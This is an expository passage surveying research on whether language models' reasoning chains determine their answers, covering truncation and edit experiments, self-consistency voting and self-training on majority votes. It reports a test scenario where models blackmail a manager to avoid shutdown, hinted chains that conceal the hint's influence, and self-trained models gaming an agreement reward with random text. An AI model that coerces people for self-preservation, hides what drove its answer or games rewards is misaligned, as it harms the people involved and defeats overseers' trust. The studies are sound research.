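An early interim answer often appears only because the model was made to give one. Mo and colleagues cut chains off partway and asked for the answer at the same point in two different wordings. In the first tenth of the chain, the two answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Two people also read 134 cases in which both wordings produced the same wrong answer, and judged that the model had settled on that answer in only a quarter of them.

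Stopping early can still work with a different signal. DEER, an existing method that Mo and colleagues tested the same way, waits for a natural break in the reasoning and stops if the model gives its trial answer a high probability. It saved 28% of tokens and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. The stopping method in *Think or Not?* also relies on the model's confidence, and it halved token use on six benchmarks without lowering average accuracy. Datta and colleagues used methods that included a probe, and saved about 500 tokens per question with a 2% loss in accuracy. But many of their questions were multiple-choice or about tools, while Mo and colleagues tested only mathematics.

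Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found that stopping the thinking after four matching readings of the interim answer and returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Stopping at the same point but letting the model write out a reply lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, apparently because the model finished some of the missing work in the reply.

### Why repeated readings are not votes

Twelve matching answers read at successive points in one chain are much weaker evidence than matching answers from 12 separate chains. Each reading uses the same text as the one before plus a few more sentences, so an early mistake affects all the later readings.

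Suppose a model misreads a question in the first sentence of its chain 40% of the time and otherwise always answers correctly. A vote across 41 separate chains returns the right answer about 90% of the time, because the model reads the question afresh in each chain. If we instead force one chain to answer at 41 points after its first sentence, and the model never corrects a misreading, all 41 answers match and are right only 60% of the time. Forcing more answers from the same chain wouldn't raise that accuracy.

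Separate chains aren't fully independent either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that different chains from GPT-OSS 20B for the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers at similar points. But sampling each chain with fresh random draws gives it a chance to avoid a mistake that another has made, which rereading the same text does not.

When a chain is cut partway through and the rest is regenerated, the new chain shares everything before the cut with the original and differs after it. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) regenerated chains this way and found that correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. They then gave more weight in the vote to answers that reappeared. Across five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, this matched the best accuracy of an ordinary vote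 with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

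## Whether changing the chain changes the answer

Sampling can only compare texts that the model produces. In the long multiplication, all 40 chains contain the same correct partial products, so more samples would not show what happens when a partial product is wrong or missing. To find out, researchers have to change the chain themselves. They do this in four main ways, shown here for the egg problem.

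| Change | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove "That leaves 9 eggs to sell" | Does the model need this step when it has the others? |
| Inserted mistake | Change 9 eggs to 8 | Does the model follow the text even when it is wrong? |
| Replaced sentence | Swap a plan to count the eggs left over for a plan to count the eggs used | Does a different idea lead to a different answer? |
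| Transplanted chain | Move the chain into a prompt with different wording | Does the text carry an influence that came from the first prompt? |

If the answer changes more often after an edit to the chain than it would by chance, the edited text must affect it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The answer may not depend on the chain, but the model may also have corrected an inserted mistake or used the same information from another sentence.

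### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested chains by cutting them short and inserting mistakes, and later studies followed this approach. They sampled 100 chains per question from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and cut each chain at each sentence in turn. They also had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the first model write the rest of the chain from there.

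In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find what share of the whole population owns at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly reached 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

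| Task | After a cut | After a mistake | Accuracy gained from the chain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12 | 23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 3.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7 | 15 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5 | 11 | 2.3 |
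| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |

How much the model relied on the chain varied widely between tasks. On ARC-Easy, it scored 96% without a chain, and changing the chain almost never changed its answers. On every task, adding a mistake to the chain changed more answers than cutting the chain short. If a model can answer correctly without a chain, cutting the chain short does little harm, but a mistake can still lead it to a different answer.

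Some of the difference may also come from sampling, because the model wrote a new ending after each added mistake. If the answers to a question split 60 to 40, two fresh chains will disagree 48% of the time even without an added mistake. A fair test therefore has to compare how often each answer appears with and without the change.

In a further test, replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a chain, as Jason Wei and colleagues had found earlier. In another, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the original wording. The benefit therefore seems to come from the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

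### Larger models and harder questions

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This fits the view that a model relies on its chain when it can't answer directly.

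The measure is flawed, however, because a weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a chain, although it has settled nothing about the question. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other families of models. To correct for letter preferences, they divided the original measure by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. After this correction, the weakest models no longer seemed to ignore their chains, but larger Llama 2 models still changed their answers less often than smaller ones.

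The corrected measure also rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, so Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures reliance on the chain. The correction itself produces part of that link. Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without a chain on every question. One always picks A, so its letter stays the same after every shuffle and it scores 1 / 1 = 1. The other always picks the correct one of four options, whose letter stays the same after only a quarter of shuffles, so it scores 1 / 0.25 = 4.

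Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty by inserting mistakes into chains that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the other cases, it either openly corrected the step or ignored it.

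The kind of mistake differed between these benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind across them. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The exact rates are less certain than the order of the benchmarks. Two people who classified a random sample of the continuations found that the model had followed the mistake in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases.

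A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer mistakes, at most 17% on any of the three benchmarks, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all of them. Training on long reasoning may teach a model to check what it has written, so a low rate can indicate either that the model checks its chain or that its answer doesn't depend on the chain.

The GSM8K result doesn't establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that the chain is decorative on easy tasks. GSM8K is one of the benchmarks where chains raise accuracy most. A model that reads an inserted "3 + 4 = 9" can easily redo the sum, write 7 and use the 7 in its next step, so it can ignore the inserted number and still rely on the chain.

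Following a mistake also doesn't prove that the chain normally calculates the answer, because the text can influence an answer even when there is nothing to work out. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed mistakes most often on global facts (53.7%), where questions depend largely on recall. Many of the inserted sentences presented a wrong option as certain, and a model that lacks the relevant fact may simply adopt that option.

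### Moving a hinted chain into a clean prompt

These tests all inserted text that the model had not written at that point in the chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model's own words and changed the prompt. They had a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 100 times each with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option and 100 times each without it. They then selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses choosing the hinted option by at least 10 percentage points.

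For each question, the researchers picked one chain that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied the opening of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with one more sentence of the chain each time, until the prompt contained the whole chain.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the chain into the prompt without the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The chain therefore carried the hint's influence into the new prompt, and the model did not immediately correct the reasoning.

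This is a problem for both simple views. If the hint had settled the answer and the chain had played no part, the model should mostly have given its usual answer despite the transplanted text. But the chain wasn't an unbiased attempt to work out the answer, because the hint had influenced its content. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A hint can slightly shift each of the many small choices in a chain, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. In their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

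Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of a chain usually state its conclusion. The gradual rise before those sentences is more informative. Even so, an argument written to justify a settled answer might also lead a model that was never given the hint to the same answer. The transplant therefore shows that the text is enough to spread the bias, but not that the hinted model needed the text to reach its answer.

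Two other findings make it less likely that the chain has no effect on the answer. In the hint experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during distilled models' chains. Macar and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the model's answer, so a hint doesn't usually determine the answer by itself.

### A hint that survives the vote

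Self-consistency can't average out the effect of a hint in the prompt, because the hint affects every chain. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a hint raises the wrong answer's share of chains from 0.3 to 0.6. The table gives the probability that the wrong answer wins the vote.

| Chains | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
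| 41 | 0.4% | 90% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 98% |

Sampling extra chains removes the error when there is no hint, but makes it almost certain when there is one. The error would be hard to detect from the votes, since agreement would be about 70% without the hint and 60% with it. Reading the chains might not help either, if none of them mentions the hint.

By contrast, a weaker hint that raises the wrong answer's share from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a single chain wrong twice as often, but a large vote still returns the right answer almost every time.

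The transplant experiment also suggests that deleting the hint halfway through a chain would work poorly, because the text already written would still bias the model towards the wrong answer. A user who suspects a hint would do better to remove it from the prompt and sample new chains from the beginning.

### When the model repairs an edit

Inserted sentences may have little effect because they don't fit the text around them. Macar and colleagues tested this with a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some reasoning models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concern.

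Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from different chains. A third group was chosen from sentences the model generated at the same point, keeping those with the intended meaning. Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rate of blackmail little on average. The model's own sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own.

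A small effect in an older editing study may therefore mean that the model ignored or repaired an unnatural edit, not that it ignores its chain in general. Large effects are harder to explain this way. In the Anachronisms task, edited chains changed most of the answers, so the models evidently neither ignored nor repaired the edits.

The objection is also weaker for mathematics, which many of these studies use. On MATH problems, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the following text in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for sentences the model generated. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A model can check "3 + 4 = 9" wherever it appears, while a general remark about ethics may be unrelated to the plan it interrupts.

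Deletion has a similar problem, because the model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain before measuring the effect of its absence. In the blackmail scenario, statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. When sentences were deleted only once, all types had roughly similar effects.

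### Steps that affect the answer and steps that don't

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to separate the steps of a chain that affect the answer from "decorative" ones. They stopped the chain after each step, added the words "The final result is" and measured the probability of the full chain's answer. They then changed the numbers in that step by up to 3, or deleted the step if it had no numbers, and measured the probability again.

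They made this comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with altered numbers in those steps too. The first comparison tests whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound. The second tests whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ · (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

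Suppose a chain for the egg problem ends with the check "7 + 9 = 16". With the earlier steps intact, the probability of $18 is 0.95 after the original check and 0.94 after an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. The check's effects are therefore 0.01 and 0.30, and its score is their average, 0.155. A test that altered only the check would measure just the 0.01 effect, which would make the check look almost useless.

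Zhao and colleagues treated steps that scored 0.005 or less as decorative. A revised version of the study, with newer models, found that nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH were decorative, as were about 35% of the steps from the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Many of the decorative steps were calculations, and some appeared to check earlier work. In one example, a model rounded a length to 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute the value more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

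When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked the model for the answer again, accuracy barely fell, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the remaining text may have included the sentence that stated the answer, which the model could then copy.

Whether a model uses a step depends on more than the step's wording. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In some cases, a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on earlier mistakes. Steering the activations along this direction while the model processed the check corrected up to about half of those answers.

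A low score could also result from the method's reliance on forced answers. In the long multiplication, forced answers stay wrong until enough of the partial products are written, so altering the first partial product hardly changes the probability of the right answer. That step scores close to zero, although the final sum depends on it.

This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores later in the chain and Jia and Mu found the opposite. When Jia and Mu let the model continue, it followed 33.5% of mistakes inserted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those inserted three quarters of the way through. An early step has little effect on an immediate answer, but it can influence more of the text that follows. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as an approximation that may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

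### Idle alone, needed together

Tests that change one step at a time can also miss information the model needs if the chain repeats it. Suppose a chain states twice that 9 eggs are left. Deleting either sentence doesn't change the answer because the number still appears in the other, but deleting both might leave the model unable to answer.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of removing one part at a time, and contrasts that method with the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever egg sentence is added first makes the answer possible, and the second contributes nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the credit, instead of the none it gets when sentences are removed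 one at a time.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from reasoning models' chains and found that at most 8.9% were individually critical. For three of the four models, the share was lower on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. If a low share meant that the models relied little on their chains, it should have been higher on the harder problems. The pattern would make sense if longer chains give a model more chances to repeat or recover a result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could do without all of its non-critical steps at once.

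*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports an extreme case in which Kimi-K2.5 scored 94 points higher on GSM8K with a chain than without one. Yet deleting a single sentence from the chain changed only about 1% of its answers. Part of the 94-point gap may exist because the model failed to give usable direct answers. Even so, the small effect of deleting one sentence doesn't show that the model could do without the chain.

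The same paper's reply to the redundancy objection treats an upper limit as a lower one. It argues that if a chain contains k separate routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. On a sentiment task, deleting a step changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time, so the paper concludes that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But if the effect is at most 1/k, a 0.1% effect means there are at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to bring the effect down to zero, since either can replace the other. GPT-5.4 may well not need a chain to judge sentiment, but its accuracy without one would be better evidence.

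Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, dealt with redundancy by removing many steps from the same chain. They used five reasoning models and kept only mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong without a chain. They removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, so the model couldn't copy it. Then they deleted steps one after another, restoring a step if removing it left fewer than four of five sampled answers correct or made the remaining text too improbable.

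With their best method for choosing the order of deletion, the remaining core averaged 18% to 31% of the original steps, depending on the model and benchmark. Most steps could therefore be removed together, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that chains contain a lot of surplus text. But the models could not answer these problems reliably without the core, so part of each chain was necessary.

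However, the core depends on the order in which steps are deleted. Deleting them in a random order usually left a slightly larger core, and an order chosen by another language model left an even larger one. If a chain states a result twice, the order can determine which statement remains. The model may therefore have used a step outside the core when it wrote the original chain.

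## Whether the majority answer is right or only preferred

Whether sampled chains compute an answer is a separate question from whether the majority answer is correct. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. A model that adds the two percentages will conclude in all 40 chains that the price is back where it started, although it is really 4% lower. The chains computed this unanimous answer, but it is wrong. If the same model recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the majority answer is right even though the chains contributed nothing to it.

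### When voting makes a question worse

Let p be the share of chains that end in the right answer, which is also the chance that a single chain is right. A large vote returns the most common answer, so its accuracy is higher than a single chain's by nearly 1 − p if that answer is right, or lower by nearly p if it is wrong.

Majority voting can therefore raise total accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the most common answer is wrong and 15% of chains are right, while on the other 40 the most common answer is right and 65% of chains reach it. A single chain solves 9 + 26 = 35 problems on average. A majority vote over many chains solves the 40 problems where the most common answer is right and misses the other 60, so accuracy rises by five points.

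In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found this pattern on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with 64 chains per question from each of two small models.

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy (%) | Accuracy of one chain (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 27.3 | 31.3 |

The worst-affected question lost 47 points, and a few gained as much as 70. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and confirmed it on the other 151.

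The percentages in the first column mostly reflect how weak the models are on this benchmark. Qwen's majority answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and each of those counts as a loss if even one chain got it right. Llama's single chains scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Voting can also lower the overall accuracy of stronger models on the same benchmark. *HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that single chains from Kimi K2 Thinking were right 85.3% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, but a vote of 16 was right only 80.3% of the time. For Claude 4.5 with thinking on, voting lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 78.8%, although it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 83.1% to 90.0%. Even if every Kimi chain was right on the questions the vote got right, the other 5 points of single-chain accuracy must come from the 19.7% of questions the vote got wrong. On those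 questions, an average of at least a quarter of the chains must therefore have been right.

Which way a large vote goes depends on p and on how the errors cluster. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, call the deciding quantity the truth margin:

truth margin = p − κ(1 − p)

Here κ is the share of wrong chains that give the most popular wrong answer. Sampling more chains makes the right answer more likely to win the vote if the margin is positive, and the most popular wrong answer more likely to win if it is negative. If all wrong chains agree, κ is 1 and the right answer wins with more than half of the chains. If they divide evenly among three wrong options, κ is 1/3 and more than a quarter is enough. Thinking mode, which Althoubi found to concentrate errors, raises the share needed to win, though it also makes right answers more common.

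### Dissenting chains are no less certain

The model might state minority answers with less confidence, in which case a vote could give them less weight. Bahuguna tested this by sampling Qwen2.5-7B again and recording the probabilities at the token where each chain gave its option letter. The measure of confidence was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the written letter's probability to that of its closest rival.

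For chains that disagreed with the majority, the median was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. About three quarters of these chains had a value above 10, or odds of more than 22,000 to one. Bahuguna set the thresholds for both results in advance and tested them on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

The votes therefore split before the model wrote the letter. This counts against one version of the stabilising view, in which the chain leaves the odds unchanged and the random draw of the answer token splits the vote. The early split also fits the earlier observation that a chain normally ends by stating its conclusion, after which the answer is nearly certain. But Bahuguna measured only the end of the chain, so the split could have come from a step of reasoning or from an arbitrary opening phrase.

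The measure did not help choose between chains either. Across all questions, 82% of right chains and 76% of wrong ones had a value above 10. But voting is between chains for the same question, and when Bahuguna compared right and wrong chains for the same question, the difference disappeared.

### What a stable preference can mean

A model that keeps returning the same wrong answer can be said to prefer it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a preference can explain, using data in which a model had answered each question in several batches of 32 or 50 samples.

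1. Take a batch whose majority answer is wrong, and measure its agreement.
2. Estimate the model's preferences on that question from the other batches, as the share of samples that gave each answer.
3. Simulate many new batches by drawing answers independently with those shares, and keep the ones whose majority answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

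A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference for each question reproduces all of the agreement.

| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4.1 models | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

The small excess above 1 comes from estimating the preferences from only three other batches. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap between the rows, since Qwen3.5-122B was right on 22% of AIME samples, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, but its ratio was 1.04.

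GPT-4.1's answers came from the computer science course that Ding studied, where each participant wrote their own prompt, while the open-weight models answered every batch with one fixed prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling method, so the results don't show that GPT-4.1 makes errors of a different kind.

Chains sampled from one prompt are independent draws from the same answer distribution, and the simulation draws from an estimate of that distribution. The ratio should therefore be close to 1 whatever happens inside the chains. A ratio well below 1 suggests that something changed between batches.

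Different prompts could have this effect. Suppose half the participants used a prompt that led to the wrong answer 12 in 90% of samples and to the wrong answer 15 in the rest, and the other half used a prompt that reversed these shares. Each participant would see about 90% agreement. The pooled preference would be split evenly between 12 and 15, so a simulated batch of 50 would show only about 56% agreement, giving a ratio of 0.62. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from batch to batch, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the real agreement, so such variation could more than explain the shortfall.

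A "preference" in this sense is the distribution of answers, and it need not exist before the chain. If 60% of a model's chains for the egg problem multiply the wrong number of eggs and get $14, that answer will receive about 60% of the votes in every batch. The preference would be stable, but it would come from a mistake in the calculation. This explanation fits Hou and Tang's puzzles, where the favourite solution changed when the researchers reversed the order of the values and rules.

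Comparing wrong answers with and without a reasoning chain gives more direct evidence. Shen and Yao asked models to answer questions immediately, then to answer the same questions with full reasoning. The table gives the percentage of immediate wrong answers that the model repeated after reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32 | 59 |

Most early errors were corrected or replaced by the end of the chain on MMLU-Pro, but most remained on MuSR's long stories. MuSR questions have few options, however, so a model that reasons afresh and fails has a fair chance of giving the same wrong answer again. A repeated answer on MuSR is therefore weaker evidence that the answer was already settled than a repeated answer on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options.

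### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers have the same meaning as it. They call these errors self-consistent and looked for them in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. This may be partly because larger models give less varied answers in general, which would turn some varying errors into self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be responsible. Trivia questions mostly require recall, so many of these errors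 may be false facts the model has learned, which a longer chain would not correct.

Methods that look for errors by measuring how much the answers vary can't detect self-consistent errors, where the samples repeat the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested one that computes entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. An AUC below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate these errors as more reliable than right answers, which makes sense because some right answers vary.

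A different model is more useful for detecting self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's activations improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

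### How far agreement can be trusted

Agreement still carries some information about correctness. In the GPT-4.1 data, Ding found that a question's agreement correlated positively with whether its majority answer was right, for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

A user might decide to trust any answer with at least 80% agreement. The table shows how that rule would have worked on GPQA-Diamond.

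| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement (%) | Majority answer wrong among these (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67 | 36–43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked for a chain | 59 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 48 |

GPT-4.1 passed the test most often, but almost half of the answers that passed were wrong. Many of these errors recurred when different people asked the question. On 28% of questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of the samples were right. Only 2.5 participants on average tried each question with each model and prompt, but they used different wordings, so one badly written prompt is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

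Bahuguna also found that agreement was an unreliable sign of correctness in two small models. When at least three quarters of Qwen's chains agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so its majority answers were no more accurate when agreement was high. Bahuguna then tested a method that returned the majority answer if at least six of eight chains agreed and otherwise took a vote of 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen, almost the same as always voting with 64 chains. Choosing the best number of chains for each question, with the correct answers already known, could have scored 48.6%.

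Agreement is more informative when a model is usually right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional examinations. Rather than only sampling new chains, they varied the question, for instance by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 77.7% of these cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

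About 90% of all answers were highly consistent. The paper's counts imply that 5.8% of these were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Low consistency was therefore a useful warning sign, but a user who kept only the consistent answers would still keep about 60% of the errors. The two models were also consistently wrong on the same items about 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so checking with a second model does not always reveal the first one's errors.

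### Recovering a right answer from the minority

When the majority answer is wrong, the right one may still be among the votes. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens, using 150 competition mathematics problems and three open reasoning models. A vote of 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 chains gave the right answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was therefore among the 16 only 43% of the time, and even a perfect judge choosing from them could not have corrected the other 57% of errors.

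Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the vote with eight new attempts. They replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one, and they tested thresholds from five to eight.

Eight more chains from the same model replaced the original answer in only 1% of cases when at least five had to agree on a new one, and never when the threshold was seven or eight. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new chains repeated the error 31% of the time, and 60% of the time no answer got five votes. New chains come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they can correct a vote that went wrong by chance, but not an error that the model produces more often than any other answer. The frequent splits also show that many of these wrong majorities were weak, unlike the errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

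Having the model write eight programs and running them on a computer worked better. With a threshold of six, this corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. An extra test with GPT-OSS 20B suggests why. The researchers either ran the model's programs or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never replaced a majority answer. On those problems, the model could apparently set up a correct method but not carry it out reliably in text, although the evidence comes from only five questions.

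A stronger model corrected more errors, but the original vote then added no accuracy. The weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.6% alone and 83.6% when Qwen3-30B could override its answer with five of eight votes. Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.0% with the same eight chains.

### Training on the majority answer

A model can also learn from its own votes. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions without using the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 chains, and the majority answer served as the label. Chains that ended in that answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made chains like the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeated with new votes from the updated model.

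The table gives the average accuracy of single chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 |

If training only made each question's leading answer more common, it could not raise accuracy above that of a majority vote over many chains from the original model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical account of this process, in which rewarding the leading answer drives its probability to 1, whether it is right or wrong. But after training, the average single chain from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat a majority vote over 64 chains from the original model on the benchmarks that Zuo and colleagues compared. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its initial majority vote over 16 chains.

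On some questions, then, the leading answer must have changed from wrong to right. The mathematical result treats the leading answer as fixed, but the same weights produce the answers to every question, so training on a question where the leading answer is right can change the model's reasoning chains on others. Such changes are hard to reconcile with the view that voting and training only stabilise an answer the model has already settled on for each question.

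Zuo and colleagues add that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose ten chains for the egg problem give $14 three times, the correct answer of $18 twice, and five other wrong answers once each. The label is then $14, but the five chains with other wrong answers still correctly earn 0, so half of the rewards are correct. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. The 92% makes the method look better than it is, because on every question with a wrong label, all the chains that earn a reward of 1 are wrong. The high share of correct rewards explains why bad labels did limited damage, but not why right answers replaced wrong ones.

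Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 26% to 71%, while its average reply shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Replies were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may mainly have learned to finish and state its answer clearly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) also cites earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones. Beating the initial vote therefore shows that the leading answers were not fixed, but it does not show that the chains became better calculations.

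### When training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in a similar way and tested it on questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On two of three training sets, it matched a copy trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the copy kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

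The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward, since the reward depends only on whether the chains agree.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a model that collapsed after training on majority answers. It worked through a problem correctly but then gave "0" as its final answer, so the calculation no longer determined its vote. If all of the model's chains do this, they agree 100% on a wrong answer, even though they contain the right result.

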